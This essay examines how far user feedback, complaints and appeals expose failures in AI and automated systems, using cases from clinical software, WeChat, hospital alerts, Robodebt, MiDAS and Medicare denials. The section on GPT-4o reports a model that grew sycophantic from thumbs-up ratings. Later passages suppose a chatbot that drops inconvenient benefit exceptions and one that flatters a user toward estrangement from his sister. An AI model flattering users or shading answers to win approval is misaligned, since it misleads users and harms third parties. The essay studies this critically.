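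The cause was three bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models. One sent requests to the wrong servers, another put odd characters or broken code into answers, and the third made the system choose poorer responses too often. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. The company's own checks hadn't detected them, so it depended on users to report them.

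The bugs were hard to report because they came and went and produced different symptoms. One user might have seen stray characters in a program while another got a vague answer and a third noticed nothing. Even in the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing bug affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) adds that Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms, which software engineers saw as a challenge in itself.

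Early reports of a fault can be hard to distinguish from chance variation. Suppose a provider normally receives 100 complaints a day, and chance moves the daily count by about 10 in either direction. A fault that adds 10 complaints a day will not stand out on any one day. Over 30 days it adds 300 complaints to an expected 3,000, while chance moves the total by only about 55. The provider can therefore detect the increase by adding up the complaints, but only after many people have encountered the fault. A burst of new users or a critical news story could also add 300 complaints, so the provider would still have to check whether a fault was the cause.

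The user reports didn't reveal the cause either, because a user who gets a bad answer can't tell whether the company lowered quality deliberately or the request was misrouted. Engineers had to investigate the system to find out. Anthropic attributed the reported problems to the bugs alone and stated that it never lowers quality because of demand, the time of day or server load.

### What clinicians noticed about their note-taking software

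Feedback can also guide repairs on a much smaller scale. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes Hyperscribe, which turns the audio of a medical consultation into entries in the patient's electronic record. Between September and December 2025, clinicians using it with real patients sent 107 comments. Four of the paper's nine authors, including the first two, work for Canvas Medical, which makes the software.

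The most common complaint, in 42 comments, was that Hyperscribe failed to produce proper entries for the record. One clinician praised most of a note but complained that the treatment plan was a single sentence. Another eight comments said that the software had attributed words to the wrong person. In one case, it recorded the psychiatric problems of a patient's father as the patient's own. The team traced this to vague instructions about identifying speakers, rewrote them, and switched to a transcription service that distinguished voices better. Only two more such comments followed.

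The clinicians reported some problems that internal tests could not have found. The team scored the software's notes on a benchmark of 823 cases, using criteria that clinicians had written. One user complained that she had to restart a paused recording before she could stop it, a problem the benchmark could not detect because it measured only the quality of the notes. The team redesigned the controls after complaints like hers.

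Comments about failures fell from 78.6 per cent of the total in September to 30.0 per cent in December, while positive comments rose from 14.3 to 45.0 per cent. Shah and colleagues take this as evidence that their repairs worked. They may well be right, but these figures are shares of comments, not error rates, and the share of complaints can fall because users send more praise. For example, if there had been 11 complaints among 14 comments in September and 12 among 40 in December, the share would have fallen from 78.6 to 30 per cent even though the number of complaints rose.

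Complaints can fall even if the software hasn't improved. Clinicians may have learned to correct a recurring mistake without mentioning it, or the most annoyed may have stopped using the software. Some complaints also end when users change their expectations. In five cases where clinicians thought the notes had too much or too little detail, the team responded by explaining how the product was meant to work. Shah and colleagues point out that comments kept arriving, which makes a general loss of interest unlikely. But the comments came from early adopters, who may not be typical, and a few unhappy users could have stopped using the software without much effect on the total number of comments.

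The benchmark gives some independent support for an improvement, though not quite the one the comments suggest. The median score stayed at about 84 per cent through three rounds of changes to the software's instructions and structure, then rose to about 95 per cent when the team switched to newer AI models. Shah and colleagues conclude that the newer models contributed more than the changes to instructions. Better instructions may still have fixed specific faults, such as the confusion between speakers, that were too rare to affect the median. To find out whether Hyperscribe made fewer errors in December, someone would have to check random samples of notes from both months against the recordings.

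### When people like the wrong answer

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o also shows how feedback can help cause a failure. During one stage of training, several *reward signals* score the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that score highly. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI had good reason to try this, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also tend to favour answers that agree with them. In its early assessment, the company believes that the new signal and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says that several changes that looked beneficial separately may have caused the problem together. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term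 feedback.

The trial before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI judged the new model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, people's preferences between pairs of answers, and their patterns of use. If users like being flattered, a model that learned to flatter from their ratings will also do well in a test that relies on their ratings. The expert testers noticed something because they judged the answers by a different standard.

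The benefits agency could make a similar mistake with its chatbot for caseworkers. Suppose a caseworker asks whether she can refuse a claim because a form arrived late. A chatbot that says "yes" saves her work, while one that correctly mentions an exception for people in hospital means she has to make another phone call. If the supplier trained the chatbot on caseworkers' ratings, it might gradually mention fewer exceptions, and caseworkers might be happier with it.

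### What the reviews of medical chatbots measure

OpenAI's online store offers customised versions of ChatGPT made by outside developers. In January 2026, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (*Do No Harm?*, 2026) collected details of 6,233 of the medical chatbots. They tested 1,500, including the 1,000 most used, by giving each a question from a medical exam five times. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, graded the answers for accuracy and completeness. The researchers also used three statistical measures to assess how uncertain the answers were and how closely they matched the medical case in the question.

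Among the 1,000 most used chatbots, these measures barely correlated with the numbers of positive and negative reviews (from −0.0449 to 0.0732 on a scale from −1 to 1). The researchers conclude that users rarely recognise or penalise clinical errors.

The result supports a weaker conclusion than that, because a count of reviews mostly measures how many people use a chatbot. The number of conversations had a correlation of 0.9999 with the number of positive reviews and 0.9656 with the number of negative reviews. Comparing accuracy with the share of reviews that are negative would better test whether users notice errors. The accuracy scores are limited too, since one exam question is a poor measure of how well a chatbot answers patients' questions. The correlations between accuracy and review counts are also too close to zero to support Ogundoyin and colleagues' suggestion that less reliable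 chatbots often got more positive feedback.

Only 573 of the 6,233 chatbots (about 9 per cent) had any star ratings, so at least 427 of the 1,000 most used had none. Of the 573, only two averaged below three stars out of five. Yet about a quarter of the tested chatbots scored 0.8 or lower for accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. Whatever the flaws in that score, someone choosing a chatbot by its stars would have found hardly any warnings.

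### Fifty million messages to WeChat

A provider that receives plenty of feedback still has to pick out the reports of serious faults. The best evidence on this comes from ordinary software. In *Can User Feedback Help Issue Detection?*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied the 50,378,766 feedback messages that users sent in a year about six services of the Chinese platform WeChat, including messaging, payment and gaming.

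Many feedback messages did not report a fault. People asked how much money they could transfer in a day, requested a yawning emoji or complained about their boss. The researchers trained a program to pick out the messages that reported a problem with the system. It classified 10.94 per cent of messages about the workplace service and 66.54 per cent of those about the main messaging service as problem reports, with the other four services in between. The messaging service's form makes users choose a category before writing, which may discourage idle remarks.

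These percentages are uncertain. The program classified about 90 per cent of messages correctly on a test set, and its results imply that about 34 per cent of all the messages concerned a system issue. But when the researchers read 10,000 randomly chosen messages, they judged that about 56 per cent did. A 10 per cent error rate can't easily explain this gap, so the program may have missed many genuine reports. With either figure, engineers would have to set aside millions of messages to reach the useful ones.

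Jiang and colleagues then sorted 509 faults that WeChat's engineers had recorded and linked to user feedback into five levels of severity. More severe faults generally drew more messages, so counting messages is a reasonable way to start. But one fault at the second most severe level drew only 15 messages, while one at the lowest level drew 10,500, so engineers working in order of message count would have reached the less severe fault long before the other.

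The tone of a message was little help in identifying severe faults. In the workplace service, 31.7 per cent of angry or unhappy messages appeared to describe one, compared with 32.5 per cent of positive messages. Length was not a reliable guide either. Users' history was slightly more useful because a few people had reported severe faults more than once, but there were too few of them to rely on.

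The 509 faults include only those that at least one user reported, so the study can't show how many severe faults went unreported. That number could be higher for AI tools, because a wrong answer is often harder to notice than a photo that won't send.

### What doctors write when they dismiss an alert

Hospitals have collected another kind of feedback for years. Their software interrupts doctors and nurses with warnings, for example that a patient is allergic to a drug or due for a vaccine. Most of these alerts use fixed rules rather than modern AI. Staff can usually override an alert, and many systems let them record why.

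Those comments can expose broken alerts. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) describe an alert that kept suggesting insulin for emergency patients, even though doctors kept replying that the patient was already on it. Investigators found a logical error that made the software overlook some earlier doses. The doctors were trying to get rid of the alert, but their replies also described the fault precisely enough for an engineer to look for it. In another study that Liu and colleagues cite, researchers used override comments to identify malfunctions in 26 per cent of a set of alert rules.

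But someone has to read the comments, and there can be many. Staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee wrote 85,886 in a year, an average of 239 per alert. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise the comments on eight alerts, and five experts rated its summaries more complete than those of two physicians (3.4 versus 2.7 out of 5). The experts judged how useful the summaries would be, but nobody tested whether the summaries led to more repairs to the alerts.

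In other settings, user feedback contains hardly anything to summarise. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.2 million overrides of medication alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Physicians had to choose an explanation from a menu. In 37.7 per cent of cases they chose the option for giving no reason, and in another 43.4 per cent they chose "physician approved override", which doesn't explain the decision. They typed a comment in fewer than 0.5 per cent of cases, and 68 per cent of those comments were meaningless, such as "Gjgfh". Roughly one override in 1,000 had a meaningful comment.

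The physicians had overridden 95 per cent of all alerts. Two pharmacists checked a sample of 307 overrides and judged 79 per cent appropriate, so the physicians were not necessarily being careless. People who have to dismiss one pointless warning after another will probably do it as quickly as the screen allows, but the same quick dismissal may hide a mistake. The pharmacists judged only 43 per cent of the sampled overrides of alerts about newly recorded drug allergies appropriate.

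Comments can be more informative when an alert concerns a decision that doctors want to discuss. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers a warning about high blood pressure in people with chronic kidney disease. The warning appeared 1,243 times and received 98 comments. Some doctors disagreed with the advice, while others said that the patient couldn't tolerate the drug or that another physician should decide.

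Without comments, an organisation can still see which alerts people override most often. At the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides in the first half of 2023, according to Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*. Overrides of one alert, about isolating infectious patients, rose sharply in April. A panel of more than 30 experts didn't recognise the alert, and technical staff found no error in its logic. Interviews with its users revealed several causes, including a change in hospital practice: masks were no longer compulsory for everyone.

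A sudden rise in overrides at the benefits agency would be just as ambiguous. The software might have got worse, but the rules or a manager's instructions might also have changed.

### Bias that no single case reveals

Some failures are visible only across many outputs. Suppose the agency's software wrongly refuses 2 per cent of applicants from one group and 4 per cent from another. A caseworker who handles 100 applications from each group and recognises every wrongful refusal will see about two in the first group and four in the second. By chance, more than a quarter of caseworkers would see at least as many in the first group as in the second. Across 5,000 applications from each group, the expected numbers are 100 and 200, and chance is very unlikely to hide the difference.

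Dai and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank whose algorithm refuses loans to Black applicants in good financial health more often than to others. Each applicant knows only about her own refusal, and any single refusal might have an innocent explanation. The pattern becomes visible when somebody collects many cases along with information about the applicants.

The best-known real example is software that helped American hospitals choose patients for programmes of extra care, which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. The software predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost and used that as a measure of need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software gave them lower scores. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than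 white patients with the same score. The researchers calculated that removing this gap would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

A doctor looking at one patient's score would have had little chance of noticing this bias. The software was predicting costs fairly accurately, as it was built to do. Patients were in an even worse position, because people who never hear about a programme can't complain about being left out of it. The researchers found the bias because they had the scores, medical records and race of thousands of patients to compare.

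People sometimes suspect bias from a few cases, and their suspicion can be hard to confirm or dismiss. In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Others, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, reported similar gaps. New York's Department of Financial Services opened an investigation into Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

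The regulator's *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found no unlawful discrimination against women. It explained that spouses who share their money can still have very different credit records, for instance if one has only ever used a card on the other's account. The regulator did criticise the bank's customer service and the lack of transparency in its decisions. The couples were right that they couldn't get a proper explanation, but the data didn't support their inference that the gap in their credit limits came from discrimination.

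The volume of complaints would have been a poor guide to bias in both the hospital and Apple Card cases. In the hospital case, a serious bias gave individual patients almost nothing to complain about, while in the Apple Card case, complaints spread quickly about a lender that turned out not to have discriminated unlawfully. Those complaints were still worth making, because they led somebody with access to the bank's data to examine it.

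### Missing information and harm to other people

Users, like reviewers, can easily overlook an omission unless they know what should be there. The clinicians who used Hyperscribe could complain about a one-sentence treatment plan because they knew what they had discussed. A colleague who read the same note a month later might think the plan was simply short. A caseworker who asks the agency's chatbot which payments a widow can claim is in the colleague's position, since she probably doesn't know the full list. If the answer leaves out a payment she doesn't know about, she can't report the omission.

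A user may also be satisfied with an answer that harms somebody else. A man who asks a flattering chatbot whether he should stop speaking to his sister might give it a thumbs-up for encouraging him to, but his sister isn't part of the conversation and can't rate it. Similarly, a caseworker may value a tool that clears her queue quickly, regardless of how it affects the people in the queue. Even if her ratings were honest, they would measure how well the tool serves her.

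Dai and colleagues want public reporting systems to accept reports from everyone an AI system affects, including patients, loan applicants and the families of chatbot users. Many of these people wouldn't know they had something to report. A patient whose record wrongly includes her father's psychiatric illness may never read the record. An applicant whose refusal letter says only that her income is too high may not realise that software misread her payslip.

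## Do appeals by the people affected expose faulty systems?

The applicant whose payslip the software misread knows what she earns, while the caseworker and the supplier's engineers may not. If she appeals and encloses the payslip, the agency can use it to check her complaint.

Whether she appeals depends partly on the refusal letter. If it states the income figure that the software used, she will see the mistake. Otherwise she may assume that she misunderstood the rules. She may not know that she can appeal, or may find out after the deadline. She may also not know that software was involved. That matters less for her own appeal, because she can contest a wrong figure whoever entered it, but it makes her less likely to suspect that other people have the same problem.

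### Explanations and complaints under the EU's AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act lets affected people ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions based on the output of the high-risk systems in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

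The right doesn't depend on the decision being fully automated, so the benefits applicant could use it even if a caseworker made the final decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, takes this to mean that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation.

An explanation might show the applicant that the software recorded five times her real income, but she would still have to challenge the refusal under other rules to get it reviewed. She also has to know that a system was used before she can ask about it. Article 26 helps by requiring deployers to tell people when they use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about them.

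Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The complainant doesn't have to be the person harmed, so a charity that has seen 50 similar refusals could complain about the pattern. But the authority doesn't have to decide any of the 50 cases. Under the text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, it must take complaints "into account" in its surveillance work and handle them by its own procedures.

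The European Commission has opened an online complaint form. According to its *AI Act complaints tool*, complainants must identify themselves, and the form accepts only complaints about systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises exclusively. These are mainly systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and systems within very large online platforms and search engines, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. A complaint about the benefits agency would normally go to a national authority. Several member states had not yet appointed their authorities when the AI Act's amendments appeared in July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

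It is unclear how useful Article 86 is at the moment. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the amendments didn't postpone Article 86. But they did postpone the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the deployer's duty to notify people, until December 2027. An agency that receives a request before then could argue that its system doesn't yet count as high-risk. The Act also doesn't set a maximum fine for breaching Article 86, so penalties will depend on national rules.

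### What 4.1 million insurance denials can tell us

American health insurers publish some of the best figures on how often people challenge refusals. Many insurers require *prior authorisation*, which means they pay for a treatment only if a doctor gets their approval first. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health research organisation KFF, reports that Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7 per cent. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5 per cent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of those they reconsidered.

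People with a strong case, good records or a determined doctor are more likely to appeal, so the reversal of four in five appealed denials doesn't mean that four in five of all denials were wrong. Multiplying the two percentages shows that insurers reversed about 9 per cent of all denials. Nobody reconsidered the 3.6 million that weren't appealed. The share of denials that were wrong at least in part could therefore be anywhere from about 9 per cent, if all of those were correct, to about 98 per cent, if all were wrong, and appeals alone can't show where in that range it lies.

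The benefits agency could receive the same appeals in two months even if it wrongly refused far more people in one of them. Suppose it refuses 2,000 people each month, and a panel decides every appeal correctly. In the second month, a faulty update triples the number of wrongful refusals and removes the income figure from the letters, so a smaller share of the people wrongly refused realise that they should appeal.

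| | Ordinary month | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 200 | 600 |
| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 60 | 60 |
| Correctly refused people who appeal | 18 | 18 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 77% | 77% |
| Share of all refusals that are wrong | 10% | 30% |

A manager who watched only the appeals would see no change. The success rate of appeals can also change while the error rate stays the same. If the agency made it easier to appeal, more people with weak cases would probably do so, and the success rate could fall even though the agency was correcting more mistakes.

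A random sample of denials avoids this problem. The US health department's Inspector General had experts examine a sample of denials that Medicare Advantage insurers issued during one week in June 2019. They found that 13 per cent of the denied requests met traditional Medicare's criteria, a figure that WTOP News' *What to Do When Medicare Advantage Plans Deny Coverage* (2026) also cites. The gap between 13 per cent and the appeal figure of 80.7 per cent shows how misleading the appeal figure could be as an estimate for all denials, though the gap doesn't only reflect who appeals. The two figures come from different years, and an appeal can add documents that the original file lacked.

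A successful appeal doesn't always mean that someone misjudged the patient's medical needs. At Duly Health and Care, a large practice in Illinois, about 60 per cent of the denials overturned on appeal had resulted from administrative problems such as missing records, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026). The patient waits just as long either way, but an insurer has to fix a confusing form differently from a bad medical rule.

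Newer figures cover 2025 but leave out the share of denials that people appealed. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that six large Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 per cent of non-urgent requests and reversed 67 per cent of the denials that people appealed. The 2024 figures covered more insurers and included urgent requests, so comparing the two years doesn't establish that denials rose or that appeals became less successful.

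Reversal rates in 2025 ranged from 40 per cent at Kaiser Permanente to more than 90 per cent at Centene. Centene may make more mistakes, its patients may appeal only in clear cases, or its appeal staff may be more generous. Incentives could also matter, because when a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The Inspector General, cited by KFF, suggests that this encourages insurers to look harder at the first appeal. Insurers in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, face no automatic outside check and reversed 47 per cent of the denials appealed.

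None of these figures separate denials that involved AI from the rest, so they can't show whether AI makes insurers' decisions better or worse. Insurers use software in some reviews but don't have to report which denials it influenced.

### Robodebt

Governments have sometimes kept using an automated system for years despite thousands of complaints about it. The best-documented cases involved fixed rules, data matching and risk scores, not today's AI models, but they show what can happen to complaints.

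Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019. Software compared each benefit recipient's annual income in tax office records with the income they had reported each fortnight. If the two didn't match and the person supplied no other evidence, the software spread the annual figure evenly over the year and calculated a debt. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no income while on benefits, but the average of A$1,000 a fortnight made it look as though she had concealed earnings.

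According to the royal commission that reported on the scheme in 2023, complaints grew quickly after the government expanded the automated version in September 2016. People complained to Centrelink (the benefits agency), members of parliament and the Commonwealth Ombudsman. Centrelink generally expected people to disprove the debt themselves, often with payslips from years earlier. The Ombudsman investigated in 2017 and recommended clearer letters and more help, but did not decide whether averaging was lawful. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that it wasn't consistent with the legislation, and the royal commission found that officials misled the Ombudsman's investigation.

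Formal appeals did expose the central fault. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that an averaged income did not prove a debt, and he made similar rulings later that year. The department accepted the results in those cases but continued to use averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish Carney's rulings, and the department did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, which publishes its decisions. Other people with the same kind of debt therefore had no ruling to cite.

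Court cases finally stopped the scheme. Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court in early 2019. The department recalculated it as zero, which could have left the court with nothing to decide. Her lawyers brought a second case for Deanna Amato. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser on such questions, advised that averaging alone could not support a debt. The government abandoned the practice that November, more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling, and the court declared Amato's debt invalid with the government's consent.

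### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and demanded repayments, often of tens of thousands of euros. Parents who could not prove that they had paid their small share of the childcare costs could lose a whole year's benefit. From 2013 the authority also chose applications for closer checks using a risk model based partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The model helped select people, but legislators, officials and judges were responsible for the harsh recovery rule.

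The parliamentary committee that reported in December 2020 examined a group of families who had used the same childminding agency. The authority stopped their payments in 2014. When parents objected, it left many objections unanswered long past the legal deadline and withheld documents from parents and the courts. The National Ombudsman took up the complaints and reported in August 2017 that the authority had treated more than 200 families improperly and should compensate them. A legal adviser inside the authority had reached a similar conclusion that March, but her superiors did not act on her advice, which became public only in 2020.

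Parents who went to court usually lost, because the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. An official who checked the success rate of appeals during those years would have been reassured by how low it was. Appeals can't reveal an unjust rule when the body hearing them accepts that rule and judges decisions by it.

The affair came to light because a lawyer for some of the families persisted, and because journalists and two members of parliament kept demanding documents. The court then changed its interpretation, the government began to compensate parents, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021. The complaints were essential because they gave the lawyer, journalists and members of parliament cases to pursue. But parents had little chance of complaining about the risk model, because they didn't know how it had scored them. The Dutch data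 protection authority investigated and found in 2020 that the use of nationality was discriminatory.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced software called MiDAS in October 2013. It looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported, and one of its methods spread earnings across weeks much as Robodebt did. The software then sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer checked. If they didn't reply within about ten days, it could find them guilty of fraud without human involvement. The penalty was four times the money in dispute, plus interest.

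Many people found out only when the state took part of their wages or their tax refund, after the 30 days for an appeal had passed. Others appealed, and administrative law judges heard their cases one at a time. A judge could clear a claimant of fraud but had no power to switch off the software that had flagged her. In April 2015 a union and several claimants sued the agency in federal court, and that August the agency stopped making fraud findings by software alone.

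The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the automated findings and concluded that 93 per cent were wrong. This is a much better estimate of the error rate than the success rate on appeal, because the review included people who had never objected. Among findings in which an employee had taken some part, about 44 per cent were wrong. The lower rate suggests that employees caught some errors, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and review that leaves about 44 per cent of findings wrong is still very poor.

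In all three countries, the people who heard the first complaints could correct an individual decision but could not, or would not, change the system. Robodebt, the Dutch affair and MiDAS show how complaints can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because an agency that repairs a fault after 20 appeals is unlikely to become the subject of a national inquiry.

### Mass complaints to online platforms

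Social media companies receive far more complaints than any benefits agency. The EU's Digital Services Act (2022) gives users at least six months to complain to a platform for free after it removes their post or suspends their account. The platform must give reasons for its original decision, disclose any use of automated tools, and explain how to object. It may automate that decision, but it can't decide complaints by automated means alone, and suitably qualified staff must supervise how it handles them.

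According to the European Commission, users have challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through these internal systems since 2024, and platforms have reversed about 30 per cent, or nearly 50 million. Most removals matter far less to a person than losing unemployment benefit, though an account suspension can destroy a small business. The figures suggest that many people will object when they know about a decision and can challenge it in the same app. The success rate also depends heavily on the procedure, since a complaint that takes 30 seconds will attract many people with weak cases.

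Like the Medicare Advantage figure for insurers, the 30 per cent is a poor estimate of platforms' overall error rate. Platforms make billions of moderation decisions a year, and users leave most of them unchallenged. Some users who don't appeal are spammers who know they broke the rules, and others may think appealing is pointless.

The ban on fully automated answers does not specify how much work a person must do on each complaint. Spending one minute on each of the 165 million complaints would take 2.75 million hours, or a year's work for more than 1,500 people. Platforms therefore have a reason to have software draft answers and employees confirm them. Automation bias could then lead an employee to repeat the original mistake, and the user would have no way of knowing.

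### What happens when review depends on a request

Colorado's new right to human review begins with a request, as do the rights to human intervention in the GDPR and in British law. The share of wrongful refusals that such a right can correct is:

share corrected = share of wrongly refused people who ask × reviewers' catch rate

In the benefits agency's ordinary month, 30 per cent of the people wrongly refused appealed. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors they see, the agency corrects 18 per cent of its wrongful refusals. After the update, when 10 per cent of the people wrongly refused appealed, it corrects 6 per cent. Even perfect reviewers could not raise these figures above 30 and 10 per cent. Training reviewers better would help the people who appeal, but a refusal letter that states the income figure might help more people, because it affects how many appeal.

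Appeals can also give a false picture of who suffers most. Suppose the agency wrongly refuses 100 native speakers of the local language and 100 recent immigrants. Thirty of the native speakers and five of the immigrants appeal, and all 35 win. The agency's records will show six times as many errors affecting native speakers, although the software made the same number in each group. If managers use those records to decide what to repair, they will probably start with the faults that native speakers encounter.

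Help with appeals can change who files them. Amy Smith, a teacher from Kentucky with bile duct cancer, received several denials for a liver transplant before she won approval with help from a company that uses AI to write appeal letters, the Los Angeles Times reports. Cheap tools of this kind could help people who can't afford a lawyer or don't know the insurer's vocabulary, but not people who don't know they have grounds to appeal.

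Lawmakers could instead require a review of every refusal, whether or not the person asks. Medicare Advantage automatically sends a denial to independent review, but only after the patient has made a first appeal and lost. Reviewing the 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed in 2024 would have taken about 600,000 hours at ten minutes each.

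## How can feedback be made part of a working monitoring system?

An organisation that waits for complaints and appeals learns mainly about failures that somebody noticed and felt able to challenge. It has to look for the rest itself, and somebody needs the time and authority to act on what it finds. AI laws require parts of this work but leave most of the details to organisations.

### What the law requires once a system is in use

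The EU's AI Act gives the main monitoring duty to the provider. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*, the provider of a high-risk system must "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on its performance throughout its lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act. The effort should be proportionate to the technology and its risks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*, the provider must also base this work on a written plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation. The benefits agency's supplier would probably not meet the duty to collect data actively if it only opened a help desk and waited for calls.

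Article 26(5) would require the agency, as a deployer, to monitor the software according to the supplier's instructions and pass on relevant information. If the agency had reason to think that using the software endangered people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it would have to tell the supplier and the national authority, and suspend use.

Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning about them and sooner if someone has died. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The payslip fault might not qualify. A family that loses its income has suffered serious harm in the ordinary sense, but a misread wage is not obviously a breach of fundamental rights, even if it affects hundreds of people.

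It is unclear how much of this applies yet. The 2026 amendments postponed deployers' duties under Article 26 until December 2027 for uses such as benefits. Digital Policy Alert lists Articles 72 and 73 as applicable since 2 August 2026 to providers of high-risk AI in certain regulated products, but the rules that classify such AI as high-risk don't apply until August 2028. A provider could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to monitor yet. In the United States, federal agencies have had to follow memorandum M-25-21 since April 2026. The memorandum calls for agencies to monitor the performance of high-impact uses and to seek and use feedback from end users and the public.

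None of these rules requires an organisation to prove that its feedback channels detect failures. They set no minimum report rate and don't require anyone to check outputs that users never complained about. Article 72 comes closest, because it requires providers to evaluate compliance, which they can't do from thumbs-down ratings alone.

### Random audits and user reports

Suppose experts pick 300 outputs at random and recognise every failure among them. If 2 per cent of outputs fail, the chance that all 300 are sound is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2 per cent. The audit will therefore almost certainly find a failure, and will typically find about six, which gives the agency a rough estimate of the failure rate.

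If only one output in 10,000 fails, the same audit has a 3 per cent chance of finding a failure (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰). To raise that to 95 per cent, the experts would have to examine about 30,000 outputs, which would take 5,000 hours at ten minutes each.

The users of a popular tool see far more outputs than any audit could cover. A tool that fails once in every 10,000 uses will fail about 100 times in a million uses. If users report 1 per cent of those failures, the provider will receive one report on average and has a 63 per cent chance of receiving at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

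| Type of failure | Chance that an audit of 300 finds one | Expected reports from a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of outputs, and users report 1% of failures | 99.8% | 200 |
| 1 output in 10,000, and users report 1% of failures | 3% | 1 |
| 2% of outputs, but users never notice | 99.8% | 0 |

Audits therefore suit common failures, including those that users can't see, such as a missing exception in an answer about benefit rules. Reports suit rare failures that users can recognise, as long as the tool has very many users. At 10,000 uses a month, the agency's chatbot would have about one such failure a month, but users would report one only about every eight years.

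The 63 per cent figure for the popular tool is the chance that a report arrives, and someone must still recognise it. At the rate in the American hospital that Unell and colleagues studied, a million uses would produce about 5,300 thumbs-down ratings, and the one reporting the failure might contain only the words "wrong dose". Reading them all would take about 88 hours at a minute each. If the readers recognise half of the reports of the failure, the chance that the provider learns of it drops from 63 to 39 per cent.

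Auditors can also use reports to decide where to look. Suppose weekly payslips appear in 1 per cent of applications and the software misreads half of them. A random audit of 300 files has a 78 per cent chance of including a misread payslip, but it would probably include only one or two, which the auditors could dismiss as isolated errors. If a caseworker reports trouble with weekly wages, the agency can check 30 files with weekly payslips and will find about 15 errors.

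### Forms that people can find and understand

An organisation can raise the report rate by making it easier to report a problem. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examines how well-known products collect feedback. University-affiliated researchers carried out the study with the online marketplace eBay. They inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that eight had no way to give feedback on those features. They then reviewed the other 32 in detail, including ChatGPT, Google Search and Amazon's shopping assistant. Twenty-four eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, each rated three products against 11 criteria, such as how easy the feedback form was to find.

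Many of the forms were hard to find. Some appeared only when the user moved the mouse over an answer or held a finger on it, and others were inside menus. Some products accepted feedback on their websites but not in their mobile apps. The wording could also be confusing. The options included "being lazy", "overactive refusal" and "UI bug", and the eBay employees found it hard to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate".

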